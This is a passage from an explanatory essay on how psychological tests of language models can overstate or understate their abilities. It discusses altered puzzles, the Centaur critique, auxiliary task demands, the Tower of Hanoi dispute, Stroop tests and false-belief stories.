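The new items make it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the answers, but they don't show that it worked them out from the meaning of the question. Every price problem can be solved by subtracting the difference from the total and halving the result. A model that had learned this method from discussions of the bat-and-ball problem could apply it to a question about rice cookers without checking that it fits. Hagendorff and Fabi thought it more likely that the newer models had learned to work through problems in steps. But they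 also found that GPT-3's score rose almost to ChatGPT's when they put solved examples before each question, so a model could get a high score by following a pattern.

A researcher can separate the two explanations by keeping the wording and changing the problem so that the recipe gives a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, ChatGPT 3.5, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and GLM-4 this way. In the altered growth problems, for instance, the quantity rose by the same amount every day instead of doubling, so lily pads would cover half the lake on day 24.

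| Problem | Alteration | Original items, average correct | Altered items, average correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | Prices became distances along partly shared routes, which do not simply add up | 99.1% | 1.5% |
| Machines and widgets | People walk together, so their number does not matter | 73.3% | 27.5% |
| Lily pads | Doubling became steady growth | 86.8% | 12.5% |

On the altered price problems, 95.9% of the errors came from using the original method. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did well when Ma and colleagues changed only the numbers but averaged 10% when they changed the underlying principle. The human comparison was weak because it relied on five laboratory colleagues, who each answered a fifth of the questions. They also did somewhat worse on the altered price problems, so those were probably harder, but they found the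 other two kinds easier after the change.

Fascendini and colleagues have since run a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 100 people for comparison. One of their riddles asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so counting the days is enough to explain it. The models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5% compared with 50.5% on the real ones.

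In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models gave answers that assumed a trick that was not there. This habit was also linked to memory. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. However, the models were tested without their extended reasoning modes and might do better with them. Results also differed a lot between models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro showing the smallest drop and taking most of the altered riddles literally.

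### Shortcuts in the items

A system can do well on new items if they share an accidental clue with the old ones. Mitchell describes a program that identified malignant skin tumours in photographs partly by detecting a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths usually lacked one. Another program, which scored as well as people on a reasoning test, relied on keywords such as "not", because answer options containing that word were more often correct.

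Hagendorff and Fabi's items also contained this kind of clue. Two weak models, a small version of GPT-3 and OPT-6.7B, got some of the machine problems right because they tended to repeat numbers from the question. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, for example, repeating "5" gives the right answer.

When researchers suspect a particular clue, they can remove it and see whether the score falls, as Pfungst did when he put blinders on Clever Hans. When they don't know what the clue might be, they can remove the information the task requires. For example, if a program still picks the right answers on a reading test after the passage is removed, it must be getting them from something other than the passage.

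Image classifiers can also depend on features that nobody planned, which is why changes too small for a person to notice can make them fail. Researchers call the changed pictures adversarial images. To make one, they calculate whether slightly brightening or darkening each pixel would push the network towards a wrong label, then shift every pixel a little in that direction. Each shift has little effect alone, but a picture can contain more than 100,000 pixel values, and the effects add up.

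So the network must have been using patterns that go with the right labels in ordinary photographs but that people do not rely on. This is good evidence that it does not recognise objects in the way people do, however high its accuracy, but weaker evidence that it cannot recognise objects at all. The researchers used the network's internal numbers to calculate its weak points. They can't do the same for a human brain, so human vision has not been tested as thoroughly.

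### Answers that are common text

Some right answers are easier for a language model to produce because they are ordinary sentences. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression* from the models' training, in which they learn to predict the next word from the words before it ("autoregression"). They expected models to favor likely text even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

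One task given to GPT-4 was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. The decoding procedure is to move every letter back by that number of places, whether or not the message makes sense. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was unlikely.

Bayes' rule suggests how this can happen:

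P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

For someone who applies the cipher exactly, the first term on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, so how common the answer is does not matter. If a model applies the cipher only roughly, several answers remain possible, and P(answer) makes the most ordinary one more likely. GPT-4's mistakes could be fluent, as when it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

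That message used a shift of 12 places. GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which is over a hundred times more common in internet text. A researcher who tested it only on everyday sentences with a shift of 13 would have overestimated how well it could decode ciphers in general.

The same researchers retested the idea on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). The model's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. It handled rare versions of tasks much better than earlier models had, such as forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, which it did correctly 99.9% of the time. But it still did better on the common versions when the material was harder. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a cipher correctly after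 repeatedly questioning its answer because the answer "does not make sense in English".

These models could evidently decode ciphers to some degree, since luck can't explain getting 47% of unlikely messages right. When the messages were common text, the models scored higher than they would have by decoding alone.

### Centaur and the missing instructions

All these problems arise in a dispute over Centaur, a language model trained to predict how people behave in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected data from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They wrote out each experiment as text, with the instructions first and then what each person saw and chose. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts, meaning they continued its training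 on this narrower material. They trained it to predict only the tokens that recorded a person's choice.

Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants for testing. For each choice these people made, the researchers calculated −ln p, where p is the probability the model had given to that choice. Lower values mean better predictions. The average was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. These averages correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice the person made. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared.

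Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. One was a familiar task with a story about magic carpets instead of spaceships, and another tested logical reasoning. In a few tasks, Binz and colleagues let Centaur make its own choices, and they report that its behaviour resembled people's. They present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli (2025) writes in *Not Even Wrong* that an earlier version of their paper called it the first true unified model of human cognition.

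People's choices follow patterns, such as repeating the last choice or switching, and a model can learn these without knowing what the choices are about. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) examined whether Centaur needed information about the experiments. They found that Centaur could beat the specialised models even with no task in the transcript, and that it did worse than those models on some tasks without the record of earlier choices.

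Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and changed the transcripts in three ways:

| Change to the transcript | Tasks (of 4) on which Centaur still significantly beat the specialised models |
|---|---|
| Instructions removed | 4 |
| Instructions replaced by an order always to output the letter J | 4 |
| Everything removed except the choices | 2 |

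Liu and Ding's results only partly support their conclusion that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical clues. Removing the instructions left the rest of the transcript in place. In one task, the transcript still showed what kind of tree each person saw, whether they planted it and how many points they won or could have won. A careful reader could work out most of the rules from that.

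The order to output J is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Centaur's job was to predict a person's choices, and the transcript showed that this person had not always pressed J. Even someone who understood the order perfectly should have predicted that the participant would keep ignoring it. Predicting the real choices was therefore a mistake only if we expect Centaur itself to obey the instructions.

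The transcripts with nothing but choices are the best evidence of a shortcut. Centaur's success on two of those tasks shows that patterns in past choices can be enough to beat the specialised models. But its predictions were significantly better with the full transcript on all four tasks. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) makes clear what is at stake by dividing the transcript into instructions (I), stimuli (S), feedback (F) and past choices (C). In its strongest form, the shortcut hypothesis holds that

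P(next choice | I, S, F, C) = P(next choice | C)

Liu and Ding found that Centaur performed worse when everything except past choices was removed, so it was not using past choices alone. It might still use the regular layout of the transcript, in which stimulus, choice and feedback follow one another, without using what the statements mean. Neither critique could test this, because neither separated the layout from the content.

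Predicting held-out participants does not settle the question either, because people in the same experiment often share habits. The unseen experiments are better evidence for Centaur, and Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* notes that Liu and Ding did not address them. The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science's questions about the critique before publication and does not appear to have published a reply elsewhere.

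When Centaur predicts a person's choices, it is given that person's real previous choice at every step, so repeating it is often a good guess. A harder test is to have Centaur play the game itself, where the only previous choices it is given are its own. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in some of these runs Centaur did not adapt at all after the rewarding option changed. On a task that measures how people balance exploring new options with sticking to familiar ones, its behaviour was far from human, although Binz and colleagues had reported a good match on the same kind of task.

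Even perfect predictions would not show that Centaur has human capacities. To predict a person who says the ball costs 10 cents, a model must give a high probability to "10 cents", whether or not it could solve the problem. A good fit to human choices is therefore evidence of how well the model captures people's habits, including their mistakes. Critics quoted in a news article in Science (2025) pointed out that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and respond with superhuman reaction times. Pirolli calls Centaur a model of behaviour "sans cognition". That may go too far, since nobody has shown how Centaur arrives at its predictions, but the predictions alone can't refute it.

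### What a drop on altered items proves

When a model does well on the original items and badly on altered ones, either the alteration removed something that was helping the model or the altered items are harder. Testing more than five people on both versions can rule out a difference in difficulty. If the two versions are equally hard, the original score overstated how reliably the model could do that kind of task. Researchers have made this argument using altered false-belief stories and letter-string analogies.

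A drop in score on an altered test does not prove that the capacity is missing. The newer models still solved half of the altered riddles. People's scores also differed by 30 percentage points between the two kinds of riddle, in the opposite direction from the models' scores, and few would conclude that people can't reason. A steady score doesn't prove that the capacity is present either, because the altered test may still contain the useful clue. For example, o1-preview's score held up when the numbers were changed but fell when the principle was changed.

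The result is also specific to the model tested. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), every researcher interviewed accepted that failures on some reasoning tasks may not carry over to the newest systems. The article also reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. The model could not have memorised the solution, because none existed. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati still suspects that such models mostly piece together reasoning from examples in their training. If he is right, retrieval is far more powerful than the bat-and-ball results suggest.

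Altered versions of famous puzzles are also hard to interpret because they cue a familiar wrong answer. People have a similar difficulty when they must name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. They hesitate or say "red", though they can name colours well. A researcher can check for this by adding new questions that require the same reasoning but don't resemble any well-known puzzle. If a model solves those and fails the altered puzzles, it has the capacity but does not always use it. If it fails both, it may lack the capacity, or something else about the questions may be causing the failures.

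## How can an AI system fail a test despite having the capacity?

A child may fail a psychological test because the question was confusing or there was too much to remember, even though the child has the ability being tested. Language models can also fail for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested. Millière and Rathkopf call these reasons auxiliary factors. They use "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model's failures always show that it lacks the capacity.

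Three kinds of obstacle can make an AI system fail a test of a capacity it has. An auxiliary task demand is something the task requires beyond the capacity under test, such as following an answer format. A computational bottleneck is a limit on how much processing the system can do before it answers. A student can face a similar limit when they cannot solve a problem mentally but can solve it with pen and paper. In mechanistic interference, one process disrupts another that would have produced the right answer. For example, a bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. Similarly, a small network trained on modular addition kept making mistakes after it had learned a general method because its memorised answers interfered.

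Auxiliary demands are easy to invent after a failure, so Millière and Rathkopf require that a demand actually lower performance and be conceptually independent of the capacity being tested. The second condition separates auxiliary demands from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder in the ordinary way, whereas turning the same sums into stories adds a demand for reading.

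### Judging a sentence and predicting it

That distinction comes from Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, who compared more and less demanding tests of the same ability. One such ability was telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The obvious test is to show a model two sentences and ask it to reply "1" or "2" to say which is better English. The model has to understand the question, compare the sentences and match its choice to a number.

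A language model also assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a researcher can skip the question and calculate how probable the model finds each sentence:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the words of the sentence, treating each word as one token for simplicity. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the method with "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". The first two words add the same amount to both totals, so the difference between the totals is

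log [P(has | every child) / P(have | every child)] + log [P(studied | every child has) / P(studied | every child have)]

The model passes if the result is above zero. It does not have to know what "grammatical" means or reply in any particular format.

Hu and Frank used 650 sentence pairs from a standard collection, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", and a second set of pairs. When they asked models about a pair directly, they presented it in both orders, because a model that always favored the answer "1" could otherwise score well or badly by luck. They also tested how well models predicted the last word of a passage, again either by asking or by reading off the word's probability.

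Two tests of reasoning had a more demanding version, in which the model wrote an answer, and a less demanding one, which compared the probabilities the model assigned to fixed options. One test used Hagendorff and Fabi's variants of the bat-and-ball problem. A model passed the easier version if it assigned the right answer a higher average probability per token than the tempting wrong one, even if it would have written something else.

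On all four abilities, the more demanding method gave lower scores. The gap was largest in models with fewer parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and in those with less training. Hu and Frank had predicted this from research on children, in which extra demands lowered younger children's scores the most. If the pattern holds generally, a demanding test exaggerates the difference in underlying ability between small and large models.

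The grammar results are better evidence for this than the reasoning results. On the reasoning tests, a model that guesses between two options gets half the questions right, but one that writes a random answer gets almost none right. Some of the gap would therefore appear even in a model with no reasoning ability, and that part would shrink as models improved. On the grammar test, guessing scores 50% with either method.

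Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to sentences can also overstate its grasp of grammar. "Every child has" is more common in ordinary text than "every child have", so a model may assign the right sentence a higher probability without a general grasp of agreement. Pairs that differ in only one word control for length and most of the vocabulary, but researchers also need pairs in which the grammatical version is not the more familiar one.

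Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that models' explicit judgements were generally worse than the probabilities they assigned to text. They concluded that failing an explicit question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge being tested. They also noted that companies often give outsiders little or no access to their models' probabilities.

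### Confidence a model has but does not report

Asking a model how sure it is adds a similar demand. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tests and compared the results with published human data. In one test, the models answered two-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer.

The researchers measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. People scored 0.714 and the models averaged 0.573, which might suggest that the models had little ability to detect their own errors.

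Hou and colleagues then reran the 51 models that answered without reasoning first and recorded the probabilities each model gave to the two options. In the 41 models with enough usable data, the probabilities scored 0.763, compared with 0.569 for stated confidence on the same questions, and they did better in 39 of the 41. They chose the threshold for "enough" after seeing the data, but the average across all 48 models for which they could calculate a score was still 0.705, close to the human figure. Most of the models contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their stated confidence reflected little of it. These results do not show that the models use this information to decide what to do.

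Another test had models bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7% of the items correctly yet always bet one sweet, which in a person would suggest a lack of confidence. When the researchers relabelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. Many of the constant bets therefore probably reflected a preference for a label.

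### Instructions that only the humans received

An experiment can also unintentionally place different demands on people and models. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on sentences with one clause nested inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabins holds are heavy". The verb "holds" has to agree with "man" rather than the nearer "cabins", and "are" has to agree with "keys", several words back. People did better than the models on the hardest sentences.

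But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had to continue the sentences without any introduction to the task. Andrew Lampinen repeated the comparison in 2023 with a few examples in the models' prompt. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did at least as well as people, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had seen.

A few examples in a prompt can clarify the task, but they can also supply a pattern to copy, as they may have done for GPT-3 on the bat-and-ball problems. Simple copying is less likely in Lampinen's case because of the deeper sentences. Whether the examples clarified the task or were copied, his result also weakens the original comparison, because only the humans had practised.

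### Digits in the wrong groups

Sometimes the obstacle is the form in which the question reaches the model. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into tokens of up to three digits, starting from the left. People who write commas in a number group its digits from the right, which keeps hundreds with hundreds and thousands with thousands. The sum 6,482,915 + 5,730,268 = 12,213,183 shows the difference:

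| Direction of splitting | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 648 · 291 · 5 | 573 · 026 · 8 | 122 · 131 · 83 |
| From the right | 6 · 482 · 915 | 5 · 730 · 268 | 12 · 213 · 183 |

When the digits are split from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it, plus any carry. For example, 915 + 268 = 1,183, which gives 183 and a carry of 1. When the digits are split from the left, the groups no longer line up, because the answer has one more digit than the numbers being added and all its groups shift by one place. The first groups, 648 and 573, add up to 1,221, but the answer's first token is 122, and the last digit of that sum falls in the next token.

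In 2024, Aaditya Singh and DJ Strouse got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to add more accurately by putting commas in the numbers, which forced the models to group the digits from the right. The mistakes on numbers without commas followed regular patterns, which suggests that the models were applying a systematic procedure to awkward input rather than guessing. The commas made less difference to the larger model. Images can cause similar problems. Models have solved ConceptARC's grid puzzles better as text than as pictures.

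Although the model scores better with commas, the original errors still matter to someone who wants to use it as a calculator, because users do not always type commas.

### Answers without working

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that usually does a fixed amount of processing for each token it produces. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer cannot solve many problems that require successive steps if it must answer immediately.

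A model can get around this limit by writing out its steps. To multiply 47 by 38, it can write that 47 × 30 = 1,410, then that 47 × 8 = 376, and add the two to get 1,786. Each result becomes part of the text the model reads when it produces the next token, so it does not have to do the whole calculation at once. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, have extra training in producing one. In a 2025 experiment, a model scored higher on hard mathematics and science questions when it could write a longer chain of thought.

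The benefit might come from putting the steps into words rather than from the extra processing. Huginn, an experimental model from 2025, helps to separate the two because it can repeat part of its internal processing many times before it produces a word. In one test item, someone is making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because something was too big. Huginn favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions, but after more it favoured "glow sticks", which is correct. Its scores on reasoning tests also rose with the number of repetitions, without any written working.

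CogBattery provides weak evidence of the same effect. Its 2-back test presents a series of letters, and the task is to judge whether the latest letter matches the one two places earlier. Some letters are lures, which match a letter in a different recent position. People answered "match" 37 percentage points more often for true matches than for lures. For the models, the average difference was 5 points, even though all the earlier letters remained visible. The only models to beat the human figure were the three that reasoned before answering. None of them had more than 14 billion parameters, while the largest model in the study had 141 billion. But the three also differed from the rest in their training, so running the same model with and without reasoning would be a cleaner comparison.

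Some researchers deliberately test models without step-by-step reasoning. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models from 2024 on tasks that people have to do quickly. They excluded reasoning models and did not ask the models to write out their reasoning, because the human versions are designed to prevent deliberate thought. In their flanker task, the model must respond to the middle letter of a string such as BBCBB and ignore the rest. When the outer letters called for the other response, the models were right about 40–60% of the time, compared with 93–96% for people.

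That choice makes the conditions look alike, but nobody has established that a model answering without writing out its working is comparable to a person answering in half a second. De Langis and colleagues also acknowledge that the result might instead come from trouble finding the middle of the string, which could be up to eleven letters long. A person sees the middle at a glance, but a model may receive several letters as one token and have to work out where the middle is.

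Allowing more computation can instead make a test overstate a system's capacity. Even a program that tries moves at random will eventually solve many puzzles if it has enough attempts and a way to check them. Success after a very long search shows that the system can solve the problem with those resources, but it may be poor evidence of how well the system understands the problem.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

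A public dispute in 2025 centred on limits on computation and output. *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

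The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The Apple researchers concluded that the models' reasoning had fundamental limits.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in a paper that listed the model Claude Opus as co-author. He later said the paper had begun as a joke. One of its objections was that the models had reached their limit on output length. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the Apple researchers had asked for every move. The table uses a low estimate of five tokens per move. Its last two columns show how often a model would get every move right if its accuracy on each move were 99% or 99.9% and its mistakes were independent.

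| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Whole list correct (99% per move) | Whole list correct (99.9% per move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 155 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 1,275 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 5,115 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 163,835 | almost never | almost never |

The output limit was 64,000 tokens, so no model could have written out the solution for 15 disks. But accuracy had already collapsed at around 10 disks, where the list of moves would have fitted easily. The last two columns suggest another explanation for part of the drop. When one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, a model that is equally reliable on every move will still appear to collapse as the puzzle grows. This would not explain why the models wrote less reasoning on the harder puzzles.

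Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote correct ones. This is evidence that they knew the method, but programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common on the web, so a model could have reproduced one from its training data. A model that knows the method may also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand steps, just as a person who can explain long division may still get a very long problem wrong.

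Another objection concerned a river-crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The Apple researchers had included such cases and counted the models' answers as failures. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later restricted the test to solvable versions, and models solved some with more than 100 pairs. They also had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which eased the output limit, but the models still had trouble at about eight disks.

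The river-crossing failures with six or more pairs therefore provide no evidence about reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi failures do seem to show that models from 2025 were weak at carrying out long procedures, but they do not show that the models could not reason. Later models may not have this weakness.

### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

Researchers have also argued for several years over letter-string analogies, such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The last letter moves forward two places, so the answer is MNQ. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that GPT-3 matched or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem, including letter strings.

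Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell suspected that the ordinary alphabet was helping the models, because it appears so often in training text. They gave GPT models similar problems with a reordered alphabet, which they printed in the question. For example, if the new alphabet begins J R T M D Q W C and JRT becomes JRD, then MDQ should become MDC, because in both cases the last letter moves forward two places. The models did considerably worse with such alphabets, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded in 2024 that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

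Webb and colleagues replied that the altered problems also require counting. To find the letter two places after Q, a model has to locate Q in the printed list and count two letters forward. The models of the time were bad at counting unless they could use a tool such as a Python interpreter. If counting caused the errors, failing these problems is weak evidence that a model can't reason by analogy.

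Millière and Rathkopf accept that people also have to keep track of positions, but argue that this need not hurt people's performance as much, since they can look back at the alphabet on the page. The same demand may be trivial for a person and a serious obstacle for a model, so a test that places it on both is not necessarily equally fair to both.

If the counting explanation is right, a model that fails the analogy should also make mistakes when asked directly which letter comes two places after Q, and it should improve when it has help with counting. A researcher could also have the model state the rule before applying it. If it says that the last letter moves forward two places and then names the wrong letter, it has found the analogy but misapplied it. If it can't state the rule but can count well, Lewis and Mitchell's explanation becomes more likely.

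### The Stroop test

In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Psychologists use it to measure executive control, which includes the ability to suppress an automatic response and give the one the task requires.

Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave the test to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a study published in June 2026. They put up to 40 words in each picture and had the models name all the ink colours. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* gives these figures for lists in which every word conflicted with its ink:

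| Words in the list | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | not given |
| 10 | 57% | not given |
| 20 | 22% | 76% |
| 40 | 15% | 24% |

People stay at about 95% accuracy even in tests that last up to an hour. When lists mixed matching and conflicting words, the models' accuracy on the conflicting words fell almost to zero, according to EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*.

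The study controlled well for some auxiliary demands. Its abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, reports that accuracy stayed high on long lists when the models read the words or when the words matched their ink colour, so list length alone was not enough to cause the failure. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, that the models also named the colours of strings of Xs almost perfectly. They could evidently see the colours and knew how to list them, but they had trouble when the words conflicted with the colours.

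Those results are evidence of interference from reading, which the test is designed to produce, but they do not show where in the system it occurs. Patel and colleagues attribute it to the transformer's lack of a mechanism for executive control, but it might also begin earlier, when the system turns the picture into numbers.

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for that possibility in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*. They tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. CLIP does not take instructions or write answers, so its errors cannot come from losing track of a task goal. When a colour word appeared in ink of a different colour, CLIP picked the right caption for the word 97.8% of the time but for the ink only about 20% of the time. When scrambled letters replaced the word, it picked the right ink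 colour about 78% of the time. CLIP's internal representation of a picture also changed more with the word than with the colour.

This can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4o, which got 91% of the colours right in five-word lists. The picture-processing stage might still lose more of the colour information when an image contains more words. A researcher could test this by showing the same 40 words one at a time in a single conversation. If accuracy stayed high, the crowded image would be the likely cause. If accuracy fell as the conversation went on, the model would seem to be losing track of the instruction.

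The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. In Teker and colleagues' tests of Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model from 2024, accuracy on single conflicting words ranged from 24% to 97% depending only on the prompt. The model scored 31% when told to ignore the written word and name the ink, and 60% when asked a shorter question that did not mention ignoring anything. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may draw the model's attention to it. They also asked several models "What color is the word in this image?", which a model could reasonably interpret as asking about the colour the word names.

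CogBattery's version of the test gives the ink colour as a written label instead of using a picture. Average accuracy across all 54 models fell from 93% to 56% when the word and the label conflicted, while people's accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. But among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the fall was only about 4 points larger than in people, and the uncertainty range included no difference. This version is much easier than a picture of 40 words, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that transformers in general cannot suppress a conflicting word.

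Patel and colleagues also had to decide which methods of answering to count. TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can do the test perfectly by writing and running a program. Patel told Dolan that both code and written reasoning avoid the problem the test is meant to create, just as a person could cheat by blurring their vision. Excluding these methods is fair if the test is meant to show whether a system can suppress reading without help, but it leaves out the most important evidence for someone who wants to know whether an AI system can reliably name colours when words conflict with them. Patel's claim is narrower than some of the headlines: "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task". Patel expects that more training data would let models handle longer lists, but regards this as practice at one task rather than general control.

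According to TechRadar, the team ran a smaller test in September 2025 on three newer models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and found only slight improvement. *What Color Is the Text?*, another paper from that autumn, reports that models had been improving steadily on colour tests but still made Stroop errors when the question was written inside the picture. Both sets of results predate the models released in 2026, so they don't show whether current systems still fail.

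## What do false-belief tests show about language models?

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Psychologists often test for it with false-belief tasks, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. Since early 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether language models that pass these tasks are tracking beliefs.

One version of the task comes from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026). David and Marta buy wine for a party, and David puts it in the garage. While he is out getting snacks, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. Where does he think it is?

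David thinks the wine is in the garage. A child who does not yet understand that a belief can differ from reality is expected to say "the fridge", because that is where the wine is. To answer correctly, the child has to set that knowledge aside and work from what David saw, so psychologists treat a correct answer as evidence of theory of mind. They often add a true-belief version, in which David watches Marta move the wine and the right answer is the fridge. A child who always named the wine's first location would pass the false-belief version but fail this one.

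In another form of the task, a child learns that a crayon box contains sweets and has to say what someone who has not looked inside will think is in it. Critics have long objected that even in children, false-belief tasks require abilities besides reasoning about beliefs.

### The bag of popcorn

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) tested language models on 40 new false-belief stories. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021. The models' training data came from before September 2021, so it was unlikely to include them. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. In the first version of the paper, from February 2023, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the next word after "She believes that the bag is full of". Kosinski suggested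 that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied the same month with eight altered stories. Four were about Sam's popcorn. The other four were about John, who puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark, who moves the cat to a box while John is away. Each alteration was meant to remove the reason for the false belief, or to ask about someone who did not have one. GPT-3.5 completed two sentences about each story, one about what the person believes and one about what Sam loves eating or where the person will look for the cat:

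| Alteration | Probability of the wrong answer, "believes" or "thinks" | Probability of the wrong answer, other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her about the popcorn | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, in plain view | 97% | 74% |
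| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

Ullman gave these failures more weight than the earlier successes. A machine that can answer 5 × 5 but not 213 × 261 has probably memorised some answers rather than learned to multiply, and an average score over many easy problems would hide this. He concluded that GPT-3.5 probably had nothing like theory of mind, and that researchers should start from scepticism because people are quick to see minds where there are none.

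The eight stories are not equally good evidence. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to expect popcorn either, so it is unclear what the model should have answered. The results also depended on wording. In all eight stories, GPT-3.5 was less likely to give the wrong answer to the second sentence, and with the transparent bag it gave the right answer, "popcorn", a probability of 58%. Ullman first reported a failure there too, but later found that an extra space in the prompt had made "chocolate" the more likely word.

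### GPT-4 and the true-belief controls

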